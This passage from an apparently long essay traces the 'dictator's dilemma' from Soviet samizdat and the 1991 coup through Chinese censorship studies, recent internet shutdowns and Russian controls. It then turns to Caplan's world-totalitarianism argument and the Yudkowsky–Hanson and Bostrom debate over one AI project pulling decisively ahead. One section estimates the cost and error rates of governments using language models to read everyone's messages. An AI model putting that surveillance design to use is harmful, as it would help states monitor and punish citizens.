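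People who could not use a printing press made their own copies, a practice known as samizdat, Russian for "self-publishing". A typist would make several copies at once with carbon paper, and readers would retype the text and pass it on. *A Chronicle of Current Events*, which began in 1968, reported arrests, trials and conditions in labour camps. Its circulation was small, but samizdat texts could reach a much larger audience when Western stations read them on air to Soviet listeners. Video was harder to suppress. Gladys and Oswald Ganley, whose study Wriston quotes, found that no government, including the Soviet Union's, had managed to stop the spread of videocassettes. Under martial law in Poland in the early 1980s, the banned trade union Solidarity smuggled taped interviews with its leaders to Western broadcasters.

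Censorship often failed to stop banned writing from circulating, but for a long time this did not bring down any government. Even if the police cannot stop people from reading a leaflet, they may still be able to stop them from acting on it. The KGB halted the *Chronicle* for about a year and a half from late 1972 and ended it with further arrests in the early 1980s. The Polish government could not destroy Solidarity's underground press, but it stayed in power for more than seven years after declaring martial law.

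Breaking a ruler's control of communication does not necessarily lead to freedom. Wriston attributes the Iranian revolution partly to sermons that Ayatollah Khomeini recorded in France and his followers smuggled into Iran on audiocassettes. Khomeini then replaced the shah's regime with another authoritarian state.

### What communication caused in 1989 and 1991

The best evidence that communication mattered in 1989 comes from the night the Berlin Wall opened. On 9 November an East German official, Günter Schabowski, mistakenly told a televised press conference that new travel rules took effect immediately. West German television, which most East Germans could watch, reported that the border was open, although this was not yet quite true. Crowds went to the crossings, and the outnumbered guards let them through. Wriston claims more broadly that radio and television spread the revolution across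 the region by showing people in each country the progress in neighbouring countries.

But most East Germans had been watching West German television for decades without rebelling. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller, in "Opium for the Masses" (2009), compared East Germans who could receive it with those in areas the signal didn't reach, such as the country around Dresden. Those with access were, if anything, more satisfied with the regime, apparently because they watched mainly for entertainment. This is evidence against the idea that seeing Western prosperity slowly turned people against communism, though it is weaker evidence about the effect of live news in the last few weeks.

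By 1989, troops were less likely to shoot protesters in Eastern Europe. Soviet troops had crushed revolts in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, announced large troop cuts in December 1988 and did not send his army to rescue the East European governments. In China in 1989, demonstrators used fax machines and foreign reporters filmed them, but the leadership sent in the army and stayed in power. Even Wriston concedes that terror like that in Tiananmen Square might have stopped the revolutions in Eastern Europe. In Romania, the government censored strictly and even made people register their typewriters, but this didn't save Nicolae Ceaușescu after his army changed sides.

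Economic weakness helps explain why Gorbachev chose not to use force. Soviet growth had been slowing for years, Western analysts put military spending at around 15% of output or more, and the oil price roughly halved in 1986, which cut export earnings. The empire depended on subsidies and garrisons, and was becoming expensive. *Moths to the Flame* emphasises the new machines but concedes that the democracies probably won the Cold War because their economies could better withstand the arms race. Defenders of the dilemma can reply, with some truth, that the economy was weak because the state had restricted information. But the absence of market prices probably did much more damage than the shortage of photocopiers, and a dictator can introduce prices without ending censorship. Shultz himself called China's attempt to release its people's talents "a fascinating test" of whether a closed society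 could open.

The Moscow coup of August 1991 looks like a better case for the technology, because the plotters tried to control communication and failed. On 19 August a group of senior Soviet officials sent tanks into Moscow, closed most newspapers and held Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea with the telephones cut off, though he followed events on foreign radio. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, denounced the coup from the parliament building, and his supporters spread his decrees by fax. They also used Relcom, a computer network that programmers at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute had helped set up the year before. It carried email between Soviet cities and had a link to Finland. Nobody shut the network down, and its staff passed on Yeltsin's statements and asked users in other cities to describe what they saw from their windows. This gave Moscow and the outside world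 reports that the plotters did not control.

Some accounts of the coup are exaggerated. Leningrad's mayor, Anatoly Sobchak, condemned it on the city's television on the first evening, which contradicts Wriston's claim that the army closed every radio and television station there and overlooked the fax machines. Even the official evening news from Moscow showed Yeltsin standing on a tank. Far more people watched television than had email, so Relcom can have directly informed only a small part of the public. It probably mattered most to journalists, officials and foreign governments. The coup collapsed on 21 August after commanders balked at storming the parliament. News of resistance may have helped persuade them that an attack would be bloody and that other units would not support it, the kind of effect Kuran described. But the soldiers still had to decide, and the evidence doesn't show that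 they would have obeyed if Relcom had been shut down.

In *Democracy and Network Interconnectivity*, Kedzie (1995) complained that the evidence so far consisted of anecdotes like these. He instead scored countries from 0 to 16 by the prevalence of four email networks and compared the scores with ratings of political freedom. Across some 140 countries, each extra point was associated with a democracy rating about 5% higher, and email predicted democracy better than income or schooling did. To check that democracy was not causing email, he used literacy and telephone lines to isolate the part of the email score that did not depend on democracy. This method works only if literacy and telephones affect democracy solely through email, which is hard to believe. The ratings are also from 1993–94, by which time many of the new democracies had already thrown out their old rulers and opened their networks.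 Few East Europeans had email in 1989, so email can't have caused that year's revolutions there. Wriston later made a more modest claim in *Bits, Bytes, and Diplomacy*, where he called technological change the catalyst of revolutions and not their cause.

The Soviet Union also had rivals. Its leaders cared about falling behind because the United States was arming against them, and its people could hear foreign stations because Moscow did not control the countries broadcasting them. Bostrom's bad singleton, a single power governing the whole world, would face neither pressure. The economist Bryan Caplan later made this problem central to his account of a world with no rival states.

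## 1991–2026: how states learned to control the internet

The dictator's dilemma depends on the claim that a ruler cannot let in useful messages while keeping out subversive ones. As the internet spread in the 1990s, many people thought this was truer than ever. The best-known version is a remark usually credited to John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group: "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it." O'Toole (2021), in *Quote*, traced the remark to a book Howard Rheingold published in September 1993. Rheingold later told O'Toole that Gilmore had denied being the source.

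According to an explanation attributed to Gilmore, the slogan began as a narrower claim about Usenet, a system of discussion groups in which each computer passed messages to several others. If one computer dropped a message because its owner disliked the subject, the message arrived by another path. The internet also sends data around a broken cable or a dead machine, but it does not detect a machine that passes on most traffic and silently drops the rest. Rerouting also requires a path that avoids the censor, and nearly all traffic between China and the rest of the world crosses the networks of a few state-owned companies.

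Filtering internet traffic is fairly easy. To open a website, a computer first looks up the site's numerical address, and the censor's equipment can send back a false one. It can also refuse connections to a list of forbidden addresses. Even when a connection is encrypted, the opening message usually contains the site's name in readable form, so the equipment can cut connections to forbidden sites. President Bill Clinton said in March 2000 that China's attempt to control the internet was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. By then China was already building this kind of filtering system, which became known as the Great Firewall.

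A few people doubted the optimists early on. Philip Agre, who studied computing and society, argued in *Some thoughts about political activity on the Internet* (1996) that the internet's basic effect is to strengthen institutions. In *Real-Time Politics* (2002) he developed this into a theory of amplification, in which people use the internet to do more of what they were already trying to do. The internet changes little by itself, but the forces it strengthens may cause change. For example, it helps both activists and police organise faster. The theory is hard to test because almost any outcome could count as amplification. But it draws attention to which side has the money and organisation to make best use of a network, and in most dictatorships that is the government.

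### What Chinese censors delete

*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, showed how selective a censor can be. During the first half of 2011, the researchers downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites as soon as they appeared, then checked later which ones had disappeared. About 13% had. The researchers could copy posts before they were deleted because most of the censors were website employees, who typically took up to a day to delete a post.

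China's censors concentrated on bursts of discussion about events that might bring people together in the streets, and deleted posts on both sides. They deleted posts attacking the government no more often than posts praising it, which suggests that their main aim was not to silence criticism. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, for example, a rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang province. The censors deleted posts about the rumour, although it had nothing to do with the government.

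Observing which posts disappeared could show only a correlation, so the same three researchers ran an experiment, published in *Science* in 2014. They opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitted about 1,200 posts with randomly assigned content. Posts about collective action were again more likely to disappear, whether they supported or criticised the government. The researchers also set up a Chinese social media site to learn what the censorship software could do. The software company's support staff advised them to employ two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

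This policy fits Kuran's theory of revolutions, in which people join a revolt after seeing that others have joined. A government that blocks such news can tolerate many complaints, and even use them to identify corrupt or incompetent local officials. But Beijing may tolerate less criticism than the study suggests. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that many of the critical posts responded to official invitations to comment on policy. The posts also date from before Xi Jinping took over in 2012, and controls have since tightened.

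Some news of protests still got past the censors. Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu, in *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (2024), found that when the microblog Weibo connected two cities more closely, protests and strikes in one were more likely to spread to the other. Most were about local grievances such as unpaid wages, and none grew into a national movement against the Party. Chinese censorship therefore seems to work by keeping protests small and separate, which is much easier than preventing them all.

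### Friction, and whether anyone wants the forbidden news

Anyone in China who wants a blocked website can usually reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), a service that encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through a computer in another country. The local network can see that the user is connected to that computer but not which sites the user visits. Roberts argues in her book *Censored* (2018) that this loophole does the government little harm. She distinguishes three methods of censorship. Fear deters people with threats, friction makes information slow or tiresome to get, and flooding buries it under other material. Most people give up when a page fails to load, and many don't realise that a censor was responsible. The few who persist tend to distrust the government already, and the police can concentrate on them.

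States can also control online discussion by flooding it with their own posts. In a 2017 study of leaked emails from a Chinese district's propaganda office, King, Pan and Roberts found that officials posing as ordinary citizens posted cheerful messages about patriotism and local achievements, often in bursts when a protest seemed possible. The officials seldom argued with critics. The researchers estimated that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year.

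Friction works worst when a government imposes it suddenly. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram, which millions of people on the mainland had used mostly for non-political pictures. William Hobbs and Roberts found that use from the mainland fell by about half overnight. But many users got VPNs to stay on Instagram. The VPNs also gave them access to Twitter, Facebook and blocked Wikipedia pages, where they began reading about politics.

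In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested whether people would read censored news if they could reach it easily. Starting in late 2015, they gave 18 months of free access to the uncensored internet to some of about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities. Nearly half of those offered access never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news sites. For four months, the researchers also encouraged some of the students to visit these sites by sending newsletters and paying small sums for correct quiz answers, which could be found on the Chinese-language site of *The New York Times*. These students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. They knew more about censored events, trusted their government less and were more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. When the free access ended, nearly a quarter of them paid to keep it.

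Access alone changed almost nothing, but foreign news did change the minds of students who had a reason to read it. Their roommates learned some of the news from them, though Chen and Yang calculated that it would not spread very far this way while so few students had access. The results come from surveys of students at elite universities, who have a lot to lose. The experiment did not test whether better-informed students would protest, but it does weaken the hope that people will look for the truth once they have a way round the censor. East Germans with Western television had behaved much like the students who received only access.

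### Cameras and unrest

A government can also use technology to find people who do protest. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, draws on almost three million Chinese government purchasing contracts and news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest. Local governments bought more facial-recognition software and high-resolution cameras after unrest in their area.

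The researchers used the weather to test whether the purchases worked. People are more likely to protest on fine days than in the rain. In places that had already bought more facial recognition, fine weather led to fewer protests than it did elsewhere. This is better evidence than simply comparing places with and without cameras, because local governments don't control the weather. But governments that buy cameras may also hire more police or get better at keeping protests out of the news. Either would make the cameras look more effective than they are.

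The study also found that companies that won these contracts later produced more software, including products for private customers. Demand for control seems to have paid for some of this industry's technology, although Shultz and Wriston had expected in the 1980s that control would hold technology back. China's economy as a whole grew more than tenfold in dollar terms between 2000 and the early 2020s, while its internet filter got stricter for much of that time.

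Chinese surveillance still cannot prevent every large protest. In November 2022, after a fire killed at least ten people in Urumqi, crowds in more than a dozen cities demonstrated against the government's Covid restrictions, many holding up blank sheets of paper. Police later used phone records and cameras to trace some of the protesters. The government dropped most of the restrictions in early December. The protests may have contributed to that decision, but the cost of the policy and the spread of the virus probably mattered as much. The protests did not threaten the Party's hold on power.

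### Switching off the network

Governments without China's filters have often shut down the internet instead. In *Rising repression meets global resistance*, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 of the 2025 shutdowns, India 65, Pakistan 20 and Russia 19. Of the total, 125 happened during armed conflict and 64 during protests. Authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest shutdowns.

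These numbers show how common shutdowns are but are much less useful for comparing countries, because a nationwide blackout and the blocking of one messaging app can each count as one shutdown. Russia's count is 19, but Na Svyazi, a Russian monitoring group, counted about 2,000 local interruptions in July 2025 alone. Access Now (2026), which publishes the shutdown counts, attributes many of the Russian shutdowns to alleged drone threats and major political events.

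Shutdowns do not always help the government that orders them. Egypt's government cut off internet access in almost the whole country for five days from late January 2011, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned less than two weeks after it was restored. Navid Hassanpour has argued that the blackout spread the protests because people had to go outside to find out what was happening. In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms. Young people already angry about corruption protested, the police shot at them, and the prime minister resigned within a week of the ban. In Myanmar, people take shelter when their phones lose signal because they have learned that it means an airstrike is coming, according to an aid worker who spoke to Radio Free Asia and is quoted by Rosson and Anthonio.

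A total blackout also disrupts the government's own work. When the Taliban disconnected Afghanistan for about two days in autumn 2025, banks stopped working and airlines cancelled flights. Iran had prepared for this problem by building, over many years, a national network on which domestic banks, shops and government services can run when cut off from the global internet.

In January 2026 the Iranian government imposed an 18-day blackout during protests, and its forces killed thousands of people. It cut the country off from the global internet again soon after the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, though domestic websites kept working throughout. On the 37th day, Khaleej Times, citing the monitoring group NetBlocks, reported that this was the longest nationwide shutdown on record (*Iran's internet blackout longest nationwide shutdown on record*, 2026). The comparison excludes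 North Korea, where most people have never had access to the global internet. According to Amjadi's *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (2026), the blackout lasted 88 days before the government began gradually restoring access.

The Iranian government survived the blackout, but that does not show that the blackout saved it. By mid-February, according to a count cited by Rosson and Anthonio, human rights activists had confirmed 7,002 killings in the January crackdown and were still investigating 11,730 other cases. A government willing to kill on that scale might have stopped the protests without shutting down the internet. The blackout probably made it harder for people in one city to learn what had happened in another, and it delayed reports of the killings.

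### Russia's change of method

Russia let its internet grow up fairly open and had to add controls later. In 2018 it tried to block Telegram, a messaging app that had refused to hand over encryption keys. Telegram kept moving to new addresses on Amazon's and Google's servers, and the regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked millions of those companies' addresses to try to stop it. The blocks broke unrelated shops, games and other services, but Telegram kept working, and Roskomnadzor gave up in 2020. This first phase of Russia's effort is a good example of the dilemma's third premise.

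A 2019 law required Russian network operators to install filtering equipment that the regulator, Roskomnadzor, controls directly. In March 2021 Roskomnadzor tried to slow down Twitter by looking for "t.co", the address Twitter uses for links, and by mistake also slowed down sites such as microsoft.com, whose address contains the same characters. By February 2026 it was confident enough to restrict Telegram again. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) describes a campaign to move users to MAX, an app whose owners have close ties to the government. Phone sellers must pre-install it, schools and universities must use it, and some people reported that they could not reach the state services website without it. MAX had 77.5 million monthly users in Russia by February.

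Mobile internet then went down every day for a week in parts of central Moscow, St Petersburg and other large cities, according to The Straits Times' *‘Great crackdown’* (2026). The Kremlin blamed foreign companies' refusal to obey Russian law and the danger from Ukrainian drones, which can use mobile networks to navigate. That explanation is partly true, but new laws also require operators to cut off any customer at the request of the FSB, the main security service, and Russian sources said the government had studied Chinese and Iranian methods.

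To reduce the damage, the authorities drew up "white lists" of sites that stay available when everything else is off. Aktuálně.cz's *Ruský režim zavádí "bílé seznamy", lidem neočekávaně vypadává internet* reports that these include banks, government agencies, online marketplaces, state-approved media and MAX, but not Telegram or WhatsApp. With a white list, censors don't have to recognise subversive messages, because they block everything except a few approved sites. But officials then have to know which sites the economy needs. This is a version of the problem Hayek described, because they cannot list a useful service that they have never heard of or that nobody has started yet.

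The shutdowns continued even though they were unpopular. According to The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026), Russians went back to cash and paper maps, and even pro-war reporters and regional governors complained. *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026) reports 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October, using figures from Amnezia, which sells VPNs and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Amnezia also found that wired connections often kept working when mobile ones failed, which suggests that the state had so far avoided much of the harm a full blackout would cause.

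### What still gets through

VPNs still helped many Russians reach blocked services in 2026. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes an interior designer in Moscow who turns on a VPN to talk to friends abroad on WhatsApp, then turns it off to buy a train ticket, because the railway's website rejects VPN users. She keeps a second phone for messages from clients. Her day fits Roberts's idea of friction, in which a determined person can still use a forbidden service, but ordinary errands give her reasons to stop. Telegram lost only about 280,000 of its roughly 96 million Russian users between January and February, but WhatsApp lost 9 million.

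A VPN hides where a message is going, but it needs a working connection. During the Iranian blackout, VPNs worked only in the rare moments when some international traffic got through, and people suspected of using them received texts threatening them with arrest. One man in Russia's Vologda region told Pedler that he had to rename his Wi-Fi network to communicate with his mother.

Satellites bypass the national network. A terminal the size of a pizza box can connect directly to Starlink, a system of thousands of low-orbit satellites that Elon Musk's SpaceX operates. This makes Starlink the best technical answer to a national blackout, but few people in Iran had terminals, which are illegal there. Soldiers and police can find and confiscate terminals, or jam them with radio noise. Rosson and Anthonio recorded 14 occasions in 2025 when someone cut off access to such satellites, in seven countries,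 compared with four the year before.

Satellite internet also moves control to the satellites' owner. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. People who escape their government's network by satellite depend on one company and the government that regulates it, and a world government would presumably control both.

Internet freedom has declined overall for sixteen consecutive years, according to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026), a report by Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on their internet freedom. Bianet's *Türkiye internet özgürlüğünde Avrupa’nın son sırasında* (2026) reports that conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries assessed and improved in eight. Iran, China and Myanmar came last with 9 points out of 100, and Estonia came first with 91. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship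 Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that only 9.1% of the world's internet users live in countries that Freedom House rates as free. But the other 90.9% include everyone in countries that it did not assess, so the figure does not mean that nine people in ten live under heavy censorship.

### Reading everything by machine

Language models have removed most of the labour that Wriston thought would stop governments from reading everyone's electronic messages. WhatsApp said in 2020 that it was carrying about 100 billion messages a day worldwide. A clerk who read one every five seconds would get through 5,760 in eight hours, so a government would need more than 17 million clerks to read that many each day.

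A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies charge by the token. If the average message has 30 tokens, the model has to read 3 trillion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million tokens, which Google charged in 2025 for text input to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheaper models, this costs $300,000 a day, or about $110 million a year, roughly the price of one modern fighter aircraft. The model would also have to read instructions, but the government could send messages in batches so that it doesn't reread them each time. One-word answers would add a little to the cost. A government could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, which would keep the messages away from a foreign company but require a lot of chips.

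Accuracy is a bigger problem than cost. Suppose a million of the 100 billion messages are about organising a protest, and the model finds 90% of them. If it wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent ones, it produces about 100 million false alarms a day, and fewer than one flagged message in a hundred is genuine. An officer who spent half a minute on each alarm could check about 1,000 a day, so the government would need 100,000 officers. A large police state could manage that, though it would be a lot of labour for an initial check.

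Automated follow-up would remove much of this labour. A second, more capable model could reread each flagged message in the context of the whole conversation. If that took 3,000 tokens per alarm at $1 per million tokens, checking 100 million alarms would cost another $300,000 a day. If the second model cleared 99% of the false alarms, a million would remain, and 1,000 officers could look at all of them. The 99% figure is probably optimistic, because two language models are likely to misread the same jokes. But the system could also combine evidence over time, since a person who sets off twenty alarms in a month is a better suspect than someone who sets off one.

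The government could also act without checking carefully, by slowing down a suspect's connection, delaying a message or sending an automatic warning, as Iran did with suspected VPN users. Mistakes matter less to a ruler who does not have to answer for them. They still harm him, because obedience no longer protects anyone if obedient people are punished about as often as rebels. People who know that a machine reads everything will also stop writing what they think, so the ruler will know less about what they might do. That was Wintrobe's version of the dictator's dilemma, and machines that are better at reading may make it worse.

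End-to-end encryption hinders mass surveillance much more than a higher price for reading messages would. On WhatsApp and Signal, the sender's phone scrambles each message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The company and the network see apparently random characters, which no language model can read. To get the content, a government has to break into the phones. In 2016 *The New York Times* reported that the Israeli company NSO charged $650,000 to spy on ten phones, plus a set-up fee. At $65,000 each, a million phones would cost $65 billion. The price would fall for such a large order, but each break-in also risks exposing the software flaw it depends on, which phone makers can then fix. Encryption therefore does little to protect one important suspect, but it makes spying on a whole population much harder.

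Encryption does not hide who is talking to whom, when or from where. A government could notice that 400 people who had never been in contact had joined the same group overnight, and send police to the organisers without reading any messages. It could also block encrypted apps and push everyone towards one that it can read, which is what critics say Russia is doing with MAX. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, calls MAX an app "built for surveillance and political censorship". Encryption protects people only while they can get software that uses it, on a phone that the government has not tampered with, and governments have much more influence over which apps people install than over the underlying mathematics.

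### Caplan's argument about a world without rivals

People in all these examples could in principle compare their own country with a freer one. Bryan Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited, considered what would happen if no freer country existed. Caplan first observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Hitler's lasted under thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union became much less murderous after Stalin died, and China began to move towards a market economy after Mao. Caplan asked whether totalitarian states are short-lived by nature or had only been unlucky.

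Caplan concluded that luck had a lot to do with the end of totalitarian regimes, and that their weak point was succession. A dictator can terrorise his rivals while he lives, but he cannot be sure that the next ruler will share his beliefs. In extracts published on the blog Econlib (2005), Caplan describes a "totalitarian dilemma". To produce loyal successors, a regime would like to keep its future leaders away from foreign ideas. But doing so would leave it dangerously far behind its rivals, so it has to let some future leaders see how other countries live, and they may lose faith before they come to power. If one government ruled the world, there would be no rivals to fall behind and no better country for its future leaders to see. Caplan therefore thought the great political danger was movement towards world government, and the great technological danger was anything that made succession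 easier.

Caplan's main example is Gorbachev. *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* calls him a "slightly squeamish risk-averse opportunist" who did not understand how dangerous his reforms were until only mass murder could have kept him in power. On this account, the Soviet Union fell because it had selected a leader who was unwilling to kill enough people to stay in power. A regime that screened its leaders more carefully might have noticed his reluctance in time.

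In a chapter he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and at 25% if it falls to one. He admitted that these are guesses, so the gap between the two conditional estimates matters more than any of the figures. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of such a regime below 1%, using a highly simplified and very uncertain calculation. Caplan worried in particular that people might unite the world out of exaggerated fear of some other disaster. Russell's plan for preventing atomic war would have been an example, although the fear behind it was not foolish.

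North Korea is an awkward case for Caplan's theory. The Kim family has managed two hereditary successions next to a much richer and freer country that speaks the same language, and Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland. Caplan could reply that North Korea has fallen very far behind, as his dilemma predicts, and has survived with help from China and, later, its own nuclear weapons. Still, if a regime can last seventy years beside such a neighbour, foreign examples may be a weaker restraint than he supposed. He has also doubted their effect on ordinary people. Commenting on Orwell's novel for Econlib, he wrote that contact with foreigners would not seriously endanger a totalitarian system and that its leaders are simply paranoid. This is consistent with his theory only if foreign examples mainly influence future leaders. But a government could screen a few hundred future leaders much more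 thoroughly than a whole population.

A totalitarian regime can also soften without any foreign example. Stalin's successors stopped the mass killing within a few years of his death, largely because they had been afraid of becoming victims. The officials of a world state would have the same reason to limit their next ruler. This is the best reply to Caplan, because it depends only on the interests of the people closest to power. But those interests lead only to a milder dictatorship. The men who ended Stalin's terror kept the one-party state and the secret police. Comparison with other countries mattered more later, when Soviet leaders began asking why their economy was falling behind.

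One of Caplan's first readers objected that a well-designed world federation would be safer than he thought, because a would-be despot could not use a foreign enemy as an excuse for emergency powers. Dictators do rely heavily on foreign enemies, but Stalin found plenty of domestic ones. Another reader answered that many countries already have constitutions that their rulers ignore, and that people in a world state would have nowhere to flee. An essay for the Cato Institute adds that a world government would have few chances to learn from the successes of other states, so even a well-meaning one could persist in a mistake.

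Caplan's argument needs at least one country to offer a better example, and the existence of many countries doesn't guarantee that. Orwell's three superstates were independent of each other but equally oppressive. Russia's borrowing from China and Iran shows that methods of control can spread among rivals too, and a ruler who competes only with other dictatorships has less reason to open up. New technology could also weaken the other restraint. Caplan was thinking of longer lives and genetic tests for loyalty, but a ruler might instead leave instructions for AI systems to enforce after his death. No such system exists yet, and a ruler who relied on one would have to trust it to interpret his wishes correctly long after he could fix its mistakes.

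## 1986–2021: the dispute over whether one project could pull ahead

Caplan asked whether a world dictatorship would last, but said less about how anyone could establish one while rival states still had armies. From the 1980s, a few writers on future technology thought an invention could make this possible if it helped its owner make more or better versions of it. The owner might then get further ahead while everyone else was still trying to copy the first one.

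### Machines that make better machines

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler applied this idea to manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined assemblers, molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. In his example, an assembler copies itself in a thousand seconds, so one becomes more than 68 billion in ten hours if the materials and energy last. Drexler thought the first state to build assemblers could use them to produce a decisive military force faster than ever before. Assemblers would remove the kind of shortage that limited the American atomic monopoly.

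Drexler and two co-authors returned to the subject in a 1991 book. One of its scenarios, in the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, has Japan leading in molecular manufacturing, Europe second and the United States catching up. Military strategists play war games with the new technology and are shaken by how much a technically superior power could do. In a paper on the Foresight Institute's website, Mark Gubrud objected to the policy many readers would draw from this, which was to make sure to develop the technology first. He argued that if every power sought safety through its own superiority, the likely result was another world war, so countries would eventually need a shared security system, which he conceded would take unprecedented cooperation.

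Nobody has built an assembler of this kind, and the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that nobody could. But the mathematician I. J. Good had already described a similar loop for machine intelligence in a 1965 article. In its central passage, which Hoffman quotes in *Paths to singleton*, Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity too. It could design a superior machine, which could design another, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

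Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. He was also comparing machines with humanity rather than countries with each other. If ten countries built such a machine in the same month, there could be an intelligence explosion without any country pulling ahead.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson debated this gap in Good's argument on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single project could build an AI that improved itself past everyone else, perhaps within days or weeks. Hanson expected AI to transform the economy very quickly, but with many competitors advancing together.

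Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same structure, yet only humans have gone to the moon. So a modest change in design can sometimes make an enormous difference in ability. He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to about 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If that average had been slightly below one, the reaction would have died out. If each improvement to an AI similarly led to slightly more than one further improvement, a project's progress could go from slow to very fast without much warning. The project would also have little need to trade, since it could make better things for itself than anyone else had to offer.

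Hanson began with economic history, estimating that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 900 years when they farmed and every 15 years once they had industry. Another jump of similar size would reduce the doubling time to weeks or months. But neither farming nor industry allowed its first users to take over the world. Britain gained an enormous empire from its early start in industry, but still had to share world power with France, Russia and the United States.

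He also gave the example of Douglas Engelbart's laboratory in California, which tried to improve its own ability to improve. In the 1960s it developed the computer mouse, on-screen editing and linked documents, and used these tools to build better ones. The laboratory did not outgrow the computer industry, and other companies hired its people and sold its ideas. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because the tools did not improve the human brains that were still doing the difficult part.

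Their main disagreement was about what makes a system intelligent. If intelligence comes from a few deep insights about design, the project that finds them might leap ahead. Hanson thought it came mostly from a huge number of separate skills and facts. If a system needs a thousand equally important parts and one company doubles the performance of ten, the whole improves by only about 1%. The company would do better to buy good versions of the other 990 parts than to develop them in secret. Hanson, who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, said in a passage Grace quotes that in most large systems "overall architecture matters a lot less than getting lots of detail right".

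The best early test came in October 2017, when the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol the year before, 100 games to none. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, since one fairly simple design had replaced centuries of accumulated human skill. Hanson answered that Go is a single narrow task. In May 2018 Facebook released a program of the same type that beat professional players, which also favours Hanson. But DeepMind had published its method, so the episode shows how fast competitors can copy a disclosed breakthrough and gives little evidence about a secret one.

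### Bostrom's comparison of two lengths of time

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compared the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with the usual gap between the leader in a technology and the next competitor. If takeoff lasts a few days and competitors are months apart, the leader will finish before anyone else begins. Several projects will go through takeoff together if it lasts decades.

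To find a typical gap, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered important.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
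| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The fusion bomb has two Soviet dates because the 1953 device was a weaker design. The 36-month gap fits the two-stage bomb that the Soviet Union tested in November 1955.

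The gaps run from one month to five years, longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. If takeoff takes months, one project might or might not pull ahead. The sample is only six races, all between the same two superpowers, each with spies and a huge budget. Other gaps have been far longer. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, and Europeans did not learn to make porcelain until the eighteenth century. But Bostrom thinks gaps have shortened as knowledge has spread faster. Even secret mathematics may not stay exclusive for long. British government cryptographers worked out two of the main ideas of modern encryption in the early 1970s and kept them secret, but academics found them independently by 1976 and 1978.

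Two projects can also go through takeoff at the same time and still be far apart in capability when the first one finishes. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its competitor. For the first nine months, people do most of the work of improving the AI. The project then reaches what he calls the crossover, when the AI starts contributing more to its own improvement than everyone else does. The AI becomes superintelligent three months later. When the leader finishes, its competitor is still three months short of the crossover.

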